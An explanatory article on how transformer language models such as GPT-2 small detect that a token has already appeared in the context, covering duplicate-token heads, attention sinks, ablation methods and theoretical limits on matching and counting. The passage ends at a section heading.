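# Membership tests in language models: how transformers detect that a token has already appeared

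## What does it mean for a language model to test membership?

A membership test is a computation that checks whether an item belongs to a set. A website runs one when it checks a new username against the names already taken. Language models, which generate text by predicting one word or word fragment at a time, seem to run one too. Researchers have found components inside them that respond when the current word has occurred earlier in the text. These components formed while the models were trained solely to predict the next word, and no engineer designed them.

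In "The doctor examined the patient and the doctor prescribed medicine", the word "doctor" occurs twice, and a model that detects the repeat can better predict the rest of the text. The second "doctor" probably refers to the same person as the first (linguists call this coreference), so earlier information about that person still applies. *The Anxiety of Influence* (Balogh, 2026) uses this sentence as a test case and mentions that detecting the repeat also lets the model adjust its surprisal, which is how improbable it rates each word.

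Membership testing can help a model predict names. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end in "Mary", and the clue is that "John" has already appeared twice. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model OpenAI released in 2019, on 100,000 sentences of this kind. The model gave the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3% of the time. Most direct measurements of membership testing come from GPT-2 small and models of similar size, which are tiny by current standards.

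### The definition and its neighbours

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 entries. The tokens received so far make up the context. Let t(i) be the token at position i. The membership test at position i checks whether t(i) belongs to the set of earlier tokens, {t(1), …, t(i−1)}. It returns yes if t(j) = t(i) for some j < i, and no otherwise. The test excludes position i itself because every token equals itself, so including it would always give a yes. A false positive is a yes for a token that has not occurred before, and a false negative is a no for one that has.

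If each word of the doctor sentence is one token, the test returns yes at two positions, the third "the" and the second "doctor". It returns no at the second "the" because the capitalised "The" at the start is a different token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that tokenizers usually attach the preceding space to a word. A less common name such as "Ralph" can therefore be two tokens, "R" and "alph", at the start of a paragraph and a single token in mid-sentence. A human reader would call the later "Ralph" a repeat, but under the definition it is not one. Conversely, a savings "bank" after a river "bank" does count as a repeat, even though the meanings differ.

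*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) gives the same test as a program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the steps a transformer can perform. Transformers are the type of network behind GPT-2 and most current language models. The RASP function has_prev marks each position whose token has occurred before. For the letters of "hello", it returns true only at the second "l".

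Membership testing is easy to confuse with several related computations. Locating the earlier copy of a token answers the membership question but also returns the copy's position j. Counting copies gives more information too. RASP's histogram program returns 1, 1, 2, 2, 1 for "hello", and these counts show which letters repeat, whereas yes-or-no answers do not distinguish two copies from twenty. Asking whether any token in a text repeats gives one answer for the whole text instead of one per position, and a program has to pool the individual answers to get it. Finally, privacy researchers use "membership inference" for the problem of finding out whether a text was in a model's training data. That problem concerns the training corpus rather than the context, and its methods have little in common with those described here.

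### What an attention head computes

A transformer first turns each token into a vector called an embedding, which has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small. GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of what Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream, a vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes every position separately. Only the attention heads move information between positions, so any comparison of a token with earlier tokens depends on them. L0H5 means head 5 of layer 0, counting both layers and heads from zero.

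At each position, a head multiplies the residual stream by learned matrices to produce a query q, a key k and a value v. The score between the current position i and a position j is the dot product of query and key, scaled by the square root of their length d (64 in GPT-2 small):

s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d

A function called softmax then converts the scores into attention weights:

A(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / (exp(s(i, 1)) + exp(s(i, 2)) + … + exp(s(i, i)))

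The sum in the denominator stops at i because the model has no access to later tokens. Every weight is positive, and the weights at each position sum to one. The head computes the weighted average of the values v(j), multiplies it by a final matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at position i.

Elhage and colleagues separate an attention head's computation into two parts. The QK circuit (the query and key weights) determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit (the value and output weights) determines what it copies from there. In a membership test, the QK circuit would match tokens by giving high scores to identical pairs, and the OV circuit would pass the result to later layers.

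An attention head is poorly suited to counting because it computes an average. If all its attention falls on copies of one token, and each copy has the same value vector, the average is the same for one copy as for 500. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this on Llama-2, a family of models from Meta. The model received a short prefix followed by 500 copies of a word, and its first attention layer did not distinguish the long run from the word on its own. The count can still affect the head's output if some of the attention goes to other tokens, since their share shrinks as the copies multiply.

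### First-position attention

Because attention weights must sum to one, a head cannot signal "no match" by attending to nothing. When no earlier token matches, all the scores may be low, but softmax depends only on the differences between them, so subtracting 100 from every score leaves the weights unchanged. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, describe the sum-to-one constraint as "a budget of exactly one".

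In trained models, a head that finds no match usually attends to the first token of the context. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head can attend to ten positions, and the first has a score of 3 while the others have 0. The first position then receives 69% of the attention. If one of the others is a match with a score of 8, the match receives 99% and the first position less than 1%. The first position's score is thus high enough to attract most of the attention by default, but low enough for a match to override it. Elhage and colleagues observed that value vectors at such default positions tend to be small, so the head adds little to the residual stream when it attends there.

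Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named this pattern the attention sink in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They suggest that the first tokens become sinks because nearly every later position can attend to them. When the researchers dropped the earliest tokens from the memory of Llama-2-13B, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose to 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens brought it down to 5.40. Replacing those four with line breaks gave 5.60, so the content of the tokens seems to matter little.

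GPT-2 small behaves similarly. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) measured attention on 300 passages of prose, mathematics and code, each cut to 40 tokens. Tokens in the second half of a passage sent on average 56% of their attention to the first position. Erasing the identity of the first token barely changed this figure, but replacing its position vector with that of the second position cut it to under 2%. The average excludes the first three and the last of the model's twelve layers, where the effect is known to be weaker. The best-known heads that respond to repeated tokens are in those first three layers, so the 56% figure doesn't show how they behave when there is no match.

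For one class of tasks, softmax attention provably needs a default token to attend to, called an attention sink. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) considers a task in which the model must output the average of the preceding tokens when a marked trigger token appears, and zero everywhere else. The paper proves that a single-layer softmax model can bring its error close to zero only by putting nearly all its attention on the first token at every non-trigger position. For deeper models, the theorem guarantees this in at least one layer and at one position. ReLU attention, whose weights can be zero and need not sum to one, solves the task with no attention on the first token. A head that should act only on repeated tokens faces a similar problem, although its trigger is a relation between two tokens rather than a mark on one. Experiments on language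 models are consistent with this. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), sinks appeared even in small models, but did not emerge in models of up to a billion parameters that used sigmoid attention without normalization.

Some newer models relax the rule. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each head in those models has a learned bias in the softmax denominator, which lets it "pay no attention to any tokens". *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) gives the extra term as exp(s), where s is a learned number. A gate can also shut off a head's output. Rizwan and colleagues cite a 15-billion-parameter model in which gating cut the average share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. They also describe Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model in which 69 of the 93 layers use linear attention, a method that keeps a fixed-size summary of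 the context instead of a separate key for every token. The softmax account above applies to GPT-2 and many later models, but not to those 69 layers.

First-position attention also complicates measurement. A head that puts 60% of its weight on the first token has probably not detected a match, unless the first token is the earlier copy. In that case, attention weights alone are not enough to distinguish a match from default attention to the first token.

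### Head types and ablation

The doctor sentence separates three kinds of head. At the second "doctor", a duplicate-token head attends to the first "doctor". A previous-token head attends to "the", immediately before. An induction head attends to "examined", the word that followed "doctor" last time, and makes it more likely as the next word. In general, after the pattern A B … A, an induction head promotes B. (In this sentence it would be wrong, since the next word is "prescribed".)

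Wang and colleagues introduced the name duplicate-token head. Balogh calls some of the same heads Bloom filter heads, after a compact data structure for approximate membership tests, and acknowledges that earlier work had found them. Induction heads also depend on an earlier copy of the current token, but they rely on a head in another layer as well. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains that when A is followed by B and later appears again, a previous-token head first copies information about A into the position of B, and the induction head then matches the second A against that information. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where a head cannot succeed by attending to words that tend to go together.

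Researchers use ablation to test whether a model depends on a head: they remove the head's contribution and see what changes. Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero, while mean ablation replaces it with its average over a reference set of texts. Wang and colleagues prefer the mean, because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the head's usual output as a constant. But the result depends on the reference set. Every sentence in their name task contains a repeated name, and averaging over those sentences would have preserved the information they wanted to remove, so they averaged over sentences with three different names instead.

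The choice of ablation method can change the conclusion. Balogh found that zero-ablating a group of four heads worsened predictions only on sentences with repeated words, while mean-ablating them also worsened predictions on sentences without repeats. A small effect is also hard to interpret, since other heads may compensate. When Wang and colleagues removed all the heads that normally copy the correct name to the output, the model's preference for that name fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over.

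### What "subroutine" claims

A subroutine is a self-contained piece of a program that does one job and returns the result to the rest of the program. Calling an attention head a membership-testing subroutine can mean three things, and each needs its own evidence.

The behavioural claim is that a head looks like it is testing membership because it attends strongly to earlier copies of the current token and weakly to other tokens, across many kinds of text. Balogh says explicitly that his results are behavioural. Such evidence can be misleading, and he withdrew one of his four candidate heads after a control experiment indicated that it attended to earlier text in general, whether or not the current token had occurred there.

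The weight-level claim is that the head's parameters compute the test. To show this, one would combine the QK circuit with the token embeddings and check that identical tokens score higher than different ones across the vocabulary, including tokens not used in any experiment. Balogh conjectured that the QK circuit works this way but did not test it. Wang and colleagues also left open whether the QK matrix acts as a "collision detector", citing a lack of time.

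A model uses a head's membership test if later components read the head's output and the model's predictions depend on it. Evidence for this has to come from interventions such as ablation, because attention patterns show only where a head attends, not what it writes or which components read it. A head could compute a perfect membership test that nothing downstream uses. Later components may also depend on a duplicate-token head for something other than a yes or no. In the name task, Wang and colleagues found that later heads relied mainly on the position of the earlier copy, which is the answer to the locating problem.

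## How can an attention head tell that a token has occurred before?

An attention head can detect repeats by comparing tokens with the dot product of their queries and keys. If each token's query and key vectors are nearly the same, the current token's query scores highest against keys from the same token. The softmax then concentrates attention on those positions.

### Scoring a token highest against itself

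Leave position aside for now, and let e(a) be the embedding of token a. Multiplying the query and key matrices together gives a single matrix, W_QK. Before scaling, the score between the current token a and an earlier token b is

s(a, b) = e(a) W_QK e(b)ᵀ

Elhage and colleagues define a head's QK circuit as the table of attention scores for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. For GPT-2, this table has about 2.5 billion entries. In a head that tests membership, each diagonal entry, which pairs a token with itself, should be the largest in its row.

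The simplest W_QK that produces a table like that is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. The score is then the dot product e(a) · e(b), which, for vectors of equal length, is largest when the two are the same. A real head can only approximate this. Queries and keys in GPT-2 small have 64 numbers while embeddings have 768, so W_QK discards most directions of the embedding space, and the remaining directions have to be enough to tell tokens apart.

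A query and key of 64 numbers each can be enough for a head to detect a repeated token. Suppose each token has a random signature of 64 plus and minus ones, which serves as both its query and its key. A signature's dot product with itself is 64. Two different signatures have the same sign in about half their places, so their dot product is near zero, with a standard deviation of 8. Attention divides the dot product by √64, so a match scores 8 and a mismatch usually scores between −1 and 1. Even the closest of 50,000 other tokens would score only about 4.

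*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) proves that random signatures let one head separate every match from every mismatch if their length grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens. Doubling the vocabulary therefore adds only a constant to the length. The proof assumes that each token has its own embedding dimension. With compressed embeddings, storing arbitrary pairs, such as countries and their capitals, requires a total key dimension that grows roughly with the number of pairs divided by the embedding dimension. Matching a token with itself should need a smaller total key dimension, because one rule covers the whole vocabulary and the embeddings can act as the signatures.

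Training can produce matrices of this kind. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) examined a small model trained on sequences of vectors in which a fixed linear rule generates each vector from the previous one. Replacing W_QK in five heads with a low-rank approximation of the identity left the model's error unchanged at 0.0001. In image models, *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers* (2023) found that the product of the query and key weights often has a clearly positive diagonal. Neither study involves repeated words, though, and the identity-like account of the heads in GPT-2 is still a conjecture, which Balogh did not test.

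GPT-2's position vectors complicate the score. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling et al., 2025) expands the first-layer score into six terms. One compares the two tokens, one compares their positions, two mix a token with a position, and the last two depend only on the earlier token or only on its position. A membership test relies on the token-to-token term, so the other five must not outweigh it.

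Kamoda and colleagues used the token-to-token term to look for heads that join fragments of a word, such as "Liber" and "tarian". They rated each head by how reliably the term ranks true partners above other tokens, with 0.5 as chance. L0H7 scored highest, at 0.88. L0H1 and L0H5, the two first-layer heads that respond most selectively to repeated tokens, scored 0.40 and 0.29, and L0H5 was the lowest of the twelve. Heads that favour copies of a token over its usual neighbours could well score this low, but the ratings do not measure the diagonal.

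### A worked example

Take the 200th position of a context, and suppose that every matching position scores 8 and every other position scores 0. The softmax exponentiates these scores, so a match counts for e⁸, about 2,981, and a mismatch for 1. The current position always matches itself. If the token has not occurred before, the current position receives

2,981 / (2,981 + 199) ≈ 0.94

of the attention, and the other 199 positions share the remaining 6%. If there is one earlier copy, that copy and the current position each receive

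2,981 / (2 × 2,981 + 198) ≈ 0.48

With two earlier copies, each of the three matching positions gets about 33%.

When there is no earlier copy of the token, a head like this therefore attends to the current position by default, rather than to the first position. Trained heads can mix the two defaults, because the positional terms in the attention score can raise the score of the first position or lower that of the current one.

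Real mismatches do not all score exactly 0. With the random signatures above, a mismatch counts for 1.65 on average instead of 1, because exponentiation magnifies high scores more than it shrinks low ones. This lowers the two shares slightly, to 90% and 47%. Context length has a larger effect. At position 1,024, the last that GPT-2 can handle, a score of 8 gives the current position only 74% when there is no earlier copy, even if every mismatch scores 0. Getting back to 94% would take a score of about 9.6. To keep the share constant, the advantage of a match has to grow, but only with the logarithm of the context length.

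Balogh's measurements on GPT-2 small are close to the even split. On average, a repeated token sent 0.478 of its attention to its first occurrence in L0H1 and 0.452 in L0H5. This match is weaker evidence for the mechanism than it looks. His test sentences are short, and at the tenth position a score advantage of only about 4.5 would give 0.478. L1H11 also averages 0.478, although its input is the output of a full layer rather than bare embeddings. The averages do not show whether the rest of the attention went to the current position or to the first position in the sequence.

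### What the head writes

A head that attends to the right place still has to write something that differs between repeated and new tokens. L0H5 divides its attention roughly evenly among all copies of the current token, including the one at the current position, with a slight decline over distance. It also treats a few very common tokens, such as the comma and the full stop, as if they were copies of one another. L0H1's attention to copies falls off exponentially with distance.

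Suppose a token t occurs at positions i₁, …, iₖ, the last of which is the current one, and the head gives them weights w₁, …, wₖ that sum to one. Each value vector comes from the token's embedding plus a position vector. Apart from a scaling factor, the head therefore passes the following average through its OV circuit:

e(t) + w₁ p(i₁) + … + wₖ p(iₖ)

The token part, e(t), is the same whether there is one copy or five. In the worked example, the total attention on copies of the current token rises only from 94% to 97% when an earlier copy appears, so almost all of the change is in the positional part.

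At position 500, a new token produces e(t) + p(500). If the token also occurred at position 200, splitting attention evenly between the two copies produces e(t) plus the average of p(200) and p(500). A later component that can detect this difference can use it as evidence of a repeat and some indication of where the earlier copy was. The scaling factor could blur the difference, because GPT-2 normalises the length of each vector before the attention layer, so a long position vector would shrink the token part. But Gibson (2025) finds in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere* that the lengths of the position vectors vary only moderately after the first 100 positions.

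The name-task study found that later heads rely mainly on the earlier copy's position, which would fit a positional message. Variengien, who co-wrote the study, suggested in an online discussion that the heads that detect the repeat write a relative pointer, the distance from the second copy back to the first, but he called the evidence for this quite small.

A head would give a clearer yes or no if it ignored its own position and attended to the first token by default, because it would then write the content of t only when t had occurred before. L0H5 instead always attends partly to its own position.

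The positional account also depends on GPT-2 adding position vectors to its embeddings. Gibson points out that modern models do not do this. Many instead rotate the queries and keys by position and leave the values unchanged. In the first layer of such a model, all copies of a token have identical value vectors, so a head that split its attention among them would write the same output for a new token as for a repeated one. To signal a repeat, the head would need another default position, or it would need to be in a later layer, where the copies have picked up different information from their contexts.

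### A neuron for distant repeats

Some neurons in GPT-2 small's first MLP turn the positional message into something closer to a repeat signal, and neuron 1168 is the best-studied example. Let f(j) be the amount that the positional part of L0H5's output adds to this neuron's input when the head attends entirely to position j. Calculating f(j) from the weights shows that it falls almost linearly as j increases and crosses zero near position 500.

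If a token at position 500 has a copy at position 200, L0H5 contributes the average of f(200) and f(500). A new token at position 500 would contribute only f(500), which is lower, so a repeat raises the neuron's input. But if f is a straight line, that average equals f(350), which is lower than the f(100) contributed by a new token at position 100. L0H5 alone therefore cannot distinguish a repeated token late in the text from a new token near the beginning.

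The other first-layer heads remove this ambiguity. Most of them attend only to about the previous 30 tokens, so their positional content depends almost entirely on the current token's position. L0H11 spreads its attention nearly evenly over the whole context, and its contribution also depends on the current position alone. *Positional kernels of attention heads* reports that the positional part of attention in this layer depends only weakly on the current token, which supports this simplification. Together these contributions rise with position and cancel the decline in f. After about 200 tokens, the total for a new token averages −0.2 wherever it occurs.

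For a repeated token, one extra quantity remains:

w₁ (f(i₁) − f(i)) + … + wₖ (f(iₖ) − f(i))

Here i is the current position. Because f is nearly linear, this sum is proportional to the average distance back to the copies. Copies an average of 100 tokens back raise the neuron's activation by about 1.0, while a copy ten tokens back adds very little. The activation depends on both whether the token has occurred before and how far back, so the neuron would give many false negatives as a plain membership test.

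Neuron 1168 responds most strongly to words that recur about once a paragraph. Very common words tend not to activate it, which the formula does not obviously predict. If "the" occurs regularly throughout 500 tokens and L0H5 attends evenly to every copy, the average distance to a copy is about 250 tokens, which should activate the neuron strongly. L0H5's mild preference for nearer copies and its unusual treatment of some common tokens may each explain part of the discrepancy. The neuron could also respond directly to the token's identity, which the calculation leaves out.

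The calculation also simplifies by assuming that all of L0H5's attention falls on copies and that the normalisation before the MLP multiplies everything by a constant (in practice the factor stays near 1.2). It doesn't establish whether any later component uses the neuron. It does show how an ablation study could mislead. If researchers mean-ablate the heads with a separate average for each position, the other heads' positional contributions survive. Researchers would then attribute nearly all of the signal to L0H5, even though the signal works only because the other heads cancel its slope.

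GPT-2 may have a more precise way of measuring short distances between copies. *How transformers can compute distances along a curve locally* describes a simplified version that uses pairs of neurons. Each pair switches on only when the token is near a certain position. A small distance signal enters one neuron with a plus sign and the other with a minus sign, and a later step subtracts one output from the other, which cancels any noise that reaches both neurons. The model omits most of GPT-2's details, so it is better evidence that the method can work than that GPT-2 uses it.

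### Matching pairs and triples

Theoretical work gives the minimum that any transformer needs for matching. *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2023) defines a task called Match2. The input is a sequence of N whole numbers from 1 to M. The output at position i is 1 if xᵢ and the number xⱼ at some position j add up to a multiple of M (xᵢ + xⱼ = 0 mod M), and 0 otherwise. Membership testing has the same structure, but the condition is that xᵢ and xⱼ are equal.

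Sanford and colleagues prove that one head with three-dimensional queries and keys can solve Match2. Their construction places the numbers around a circle, at angles θᵢ = 2πxᵢ/M, and sets

q(i) = c (cos θᵢ, sin θᵢ, 1)

k(j) = (cos θⱼ, −sin θⱼ, 0)

The dot product is c · cos(θᵢ + θⱼ), which reaches its maximum of c exactly when the two numbers match. The construction also appends a blank token with key (0, 0, 1), which always scores c. The blank token has value 0, and every other token has value 1. With β matches, the attention splits evenly over β + 1 positions, and the head outputs about β/(β + 1). This fraction is 0 when nothing matches and at least 1/2 when something does, so a tiny MLP can distinguish the two cases.

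Removing the minus sign from the key changes the score to c · cos(θᵢ − θⱼ), which turns this into a test of equality. The current position now always counts as one match, so the output is 1/2 for a new token and 2/3 for a token with one earlier copy. A threshold between those values completes the membership test.

Three dimensions are enough for a vocabulary of any size, but only if the scores can be enormous. Neighbouring numbers on the circle are so close together that c must grow with M² times the logarithm of N. For a vocabulary of 50,000, M² alone is 2.5 billion. If the number of dimensions is proportional to the logarithm of the vocabulary size, different tokens can be nearly at right angles to each other, and moderate scores are enough. A trained head with 64 dimensions is much more likely to resemble this second arrangement. *Fast attention mechanisms* (2025) proves that Match2 can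 be solved without comparing all pairs of positions, using one head that looks up approximate nearest neighbours and an embedding dimension of 1.

Triples are much harder to detect. In Match3, the output at position i is 1 if xᵢ and two other numbers in the sequence add up to a multiple of M. Sanford and colleagues prove that a single attention layer cannot solve this unless the product of its embedding dimension, number of heads and bits of precision grows at least about as fast as N / log log N. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) also rules out small one-layer models, without assuming limited precision. Standard attention scores positions in pairs, so it cannot score a triple directly. Sanford and colleagues show that a modified form that scores three positions together solves Match3 with one head.

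Sanford and colleagues conjecture that a small model cannot solve Match3 even with many layers, but this has not been proved. *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (2026) gives a conditional result in the same direction for a related problem about triples of vectors. *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025) adds some experimental support. It trained models of about 1,000 parameters on Match3 with sequences of 16 numbers, and standard attention consistently lagged behind two methods that do three-way computation as the amount of data and the number of layers grew.

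Sanford and colleagues suspect that language rarely requires matching arbitrary triples, because other clues reduce the problem to pairs. If two members of the triple are always next to each other, for example, two small layers are enough. The first adds each number to its neighbour, and the second runs Match2 on the sums. An induction head works similarly, with a previous-token head doing the job of the first layer. According to *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026), Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky later proved that to do the induction task in one layer, the product of heads, dimension and precision must grow in proportion to context length. So one small layer can find an earlier copy of a token, but finding what came after it takes a second layer or a very large first one.

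### Counting copies

Counting is harder for a head than testing membership, because the softmax divides by the count that the model needs. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) studies a task called Query Count, in which the model receives n tokens from a vocabulary of size m and must output how many times the last token occurs, including the last position itself. A membership test only has to determine whether this count is at least 2.

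In their first solution, CountAttend, the last token attends only to its own copies, as in the identity-like head described above. If there are c copies, each gets a weight of about 1/c. A positional tag in the last token's value vector lets the model read off the weight on that token. The MLP then has to convert 1/c into c.

The attention part is cheap. The embedding dimension only has to grow with the logarithm of m, and the match score T has to satisfy

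T ≥ log(2n) / (1 − J)

where J is the largest dot product between the embeddings of two different tokens, each of length one. In the 200-position example, where mismatches score 0, this requires a score of about 6, so a score of 8 is enough even for exact counting.

Recovering the count from the attention weight takes a large MLP. Counts of 1 and 2 give weights of 1 and 0.5, which are easy to separate, but counts of 99 and 100 give weights that differ by only 0.0001. An MLP with the usual ReLU neurons computes a function made of straight segments, and Yehudai and colleagues prove that the number of segments must grow in proportion to n to follow the curve 1/x closely enough. Their construction uses four neurons for each possible count, so GPT-2's maximum of 1,024 tokens would require 4,096 neurons, more than the 3,072 in each of GPT-2 small's MLPs. A membership test needs only a small fraction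 of these neurons because it compares the weight with a single threshold between 1/2 and 1.

The second solution builds a histogram. Each token in the vocabulary has its own embedding dimension, and the head attends equally to every position, without matching tokens. Its averaged output then contains each token's share of the context, and the MLP looks up the entry for the current token. But the embedding needs at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens. When the vocabulary is at least twice the dimension, tokens interfere with one another, and Yehudai and colleagues prove that some inputs give an error of order √n or more. GPT-2 small has about 65 times as many tokens as embedding dimensions, which rules out an exact histogram of its vocabulary.

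Both solutions need some information about position or length. Without it, repeating an entire sequence twice leaves every average unchanged, although every count doubles.

Yehudai and colleagues also trained small transformers to count. With embedding dimensions of 16 to 64, accuracy fell steadily as the vocabulary grew, until the models did no better than guessing the average count. More layers and heads delayed this but did not prevent it. Yehudai and colleagues then tested four language models from 2024, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on lists of up to 30 numbers and required an immediate answer. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 got much worse as the lists grew longer, while Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5 did far better but also declined. These models are much smaller than today's leading ones, and each condition had only ten lists, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

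In *Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2025) trained one-layer models to output how often each token in a sequence occurs. In their main experiments, the sequences had ten tokens from an alphabet of 32. A single hidden neuron in the MLP can be enough if the model has a start token and its embedding dimension is larger than the alphabet. Without a start token, softmax models came close to perfect accuracy only when the MLP had at least about as many hidden neurons as there were tokens in the alphabet.

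Softmax weights sum to one, so any component that every token shares also adds up to one, whatever the sequence contains, and carries no information about the count. A start token solves this because it takes part in the softmax but isn't one of the items being counted. Its share of the attention therefore varies with the number of copies, and one neuron can detect that change. The blank token in Match2 and the positional tag in CountAttend solve the same problem.

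Behrens and colleagues call this strategy relation-based counting and contrast it with inventory-based counting, in which the MLP has a separate neuron for each token. They inspected a trained model with a start token and 99.9% accuracy. The start token's share of attention tracked the count, but the model had learned the comparison in reverse, with low attention between identical tokens and high attention between different ones. A head can therefore also detect repeats by attending less to earlier copies.

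### Detecting any repeat from a single position

For a single layer, detecting whether any token in the context repeats is much harder than a membership test, where the current token determines what to look for. The last position has to report a repeat of any token, but it receives only one weighted average from each head.

Yehudai and colleagues prove a limit on this using a known result about the set disjointness problem. In this problem, Alice and Bob each hold a subset of the same n items and want to find out whether their subsets share an item. Andrew Yao showed in 1979 that any deterministic method requires them to exchange at least n bits in the worst case.

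To connect it to transformers, Alice writes the first half of a text and Bob the second. For each item, Alice writes the item's token if it is in her subset and otherwise writes a filler token that occurs nowhere else. Bob does the same for his subset, using his own fillers. A token then appears twice exactly when both subsets contain the corresponding item. Both know the text's final token in advance, and the model must give its answer at that position.

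Now suppose a one-layer transformer can solve the task. Alice and Bob could simulate it between them. For each head, Alice computes her half of the softmax denominator and sends it to Bob, who adds his half and returns the total. Alice then sends her part of the weighted average of values. Bob adds his part, runs the MLP and reads the answer. With h heads, vectors of dimension d and p bits per number, the messages take on the order of dhp bits. Since no method can use fewer than n bits, dhp must grow at least in proportion to n, or to the size of the vocabulary m if that is smaller:

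dhp ≥ Ω(min(m, n))

Ω means "at least some constant times". The size of the MLP makes no difference, because Bob runs it without further messages.

The bound describes how the requirement grows, and it doesn't rule out the task for GPT-2 small. Each of the model's layers has 12 heads with 64 dimensions each, which at 16 bits per number comes to 12,288 bits, well above its maximum context of 1,024 tokens. The bound becomes restrictive when the context and the vocabulary are both large compared with the layer's capacity.

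A second layer removes the bottleneck. In the first layer, every position runs its own membership test, so the answers are spread over n positions instead of passing through one. In the second, the last position attends to any position where the test found a repeat. *InfoFlow* (2026) proves a similar gap between one and two layers for a continuous version of the problem, in which the model must find how close any two vectors in a sequence come to being exact opposites. Two layers with one head each can do this to any desired accuracy, while a single layer has difficulty.

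The communication argument does not extend to deeper models, because the first layer of a two-layer transformer can mix information at every position before the second layer reads it. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) uses communication arguments to bound recurrent networks and one-layer transformers. It also shows that for any division of the N input positions into two equal halves, there is a small two-layer transformer whose output Alice and Bob can compute only by exchanging at least N/2 bits. Proving that two-layer transformers cannot do some task would therefore require a different method.

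## Which heads in trained models do this, and how were they found?

In GPT-2 small, the heads that respond most selectively to repeated tokens are L0H1, L0H5 and L1H11. Some studies add L3H0, whose status is disputed. Researchers have looked for such heads by tracing a task back through the model, testing every head on matched sentences, decomposing the heads' outputs, and observing how heads behave on ordinary text. The results of these methods only partly agree.

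### Tracing a task backwards

The term duplicate-token head comes from the name task, where the model should predict "Mary" and the repeated name is "John". Wang and colleagues worked backwards from this prediction, looking first for heads that directly affected the scores of the two names, then for heads that influenced those heads, and so on towards the first layer. They measured influence by the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for the two names before it turns them into probabilities. The intact model's average logit difference is 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the correct name.

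Their technique, path patching, needs a second sentence with the same grammar but no repeated name, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". To test whether L0H1 supplies information to L8H6, the researchers run the model on both sentences and store every head's output. They then run the original sentence again, replace L0H1's output with its output from the second sentence, and hold every other head at its original output. This yields the input that L8H6 would have received if only L0H1 had changed. Finally, they run the original sentence once more, feed that input to L8H6 alone, and let everything after it respond normally. If the logit difference drops, L8H6 was using information from L0H1. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

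Holding the other heads fixed blocks indirect routes, in which L0H1 influences L8H6 through another head. Plain ablation measures the combined effect of all routes. Path patching can also measure a head's effects on another head's queries, keys and values separately. The MLPs are not held fixed, so a "direct" path can still pass through them.

Wang and colleagues worked back in this way to four heads in layers 7 and 8 that steer the model away from the repeated name. Four earlier heads strongly affected the values of that group. Two of these, L0H1 and L3H0, attended from the second "John" to the first, so Wang and colleagues called them duplicate-token heads. The other two, L5H5 and L6H9, attended from the second "John" to the word after the first, as induction heads do. L0H1 and L3H0 also affected the keys of the later group, but with the opposite sign, which a single figure for either head's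 importance would hide.

Tracing the keys also led to L0H10, which Wang and colleagues called a fuzzy duplicate-token head. It attends from the second "John" to the first, but also gives noticeable weight to the words in between. On ordinary web text, it attends strongly to the current token, and it attends to an earlier copy when the current token is a repeated name.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) applied the same approach to a second task and found a duplicate-token head, L6H4, in GPT-2 medium. The task consists of questions about coloured objects. For instance, a prompt lists a red pen and a green book, then asks what colour the pen is. L6H4 attends from the object in the question to its earlier mention. Here the repeat indicates which item is relevant, whereas in the name task it indicates which name to avoid.

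Path patching finds only the heads that matter for the chosen task, and it does not show what else they do. L0H1, for example, also matters when GPT-2 small continues sequences. Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) studied this task in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, using prompts in which one person is born in February, the next in March and so on. They mean-ablated components one by one, replacing each component's output with its average over prompts with scrambled sequences, and kept the components that the model needed to retain 80% of its performance. Removing L0H1 from the resulting circuit cut performance by 44% for numerals, 79% for number words and 52% for months.

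The months in these prompts do not repeat. Words such as "born" do, but they also repeat in the scrambled prompts, so the averaging should preserve that information. The loss probably comes from something else that L0H1 writes, possibly the identity of the month itself, which such a head can pass on even without an earlier copy.

### The duplicate score

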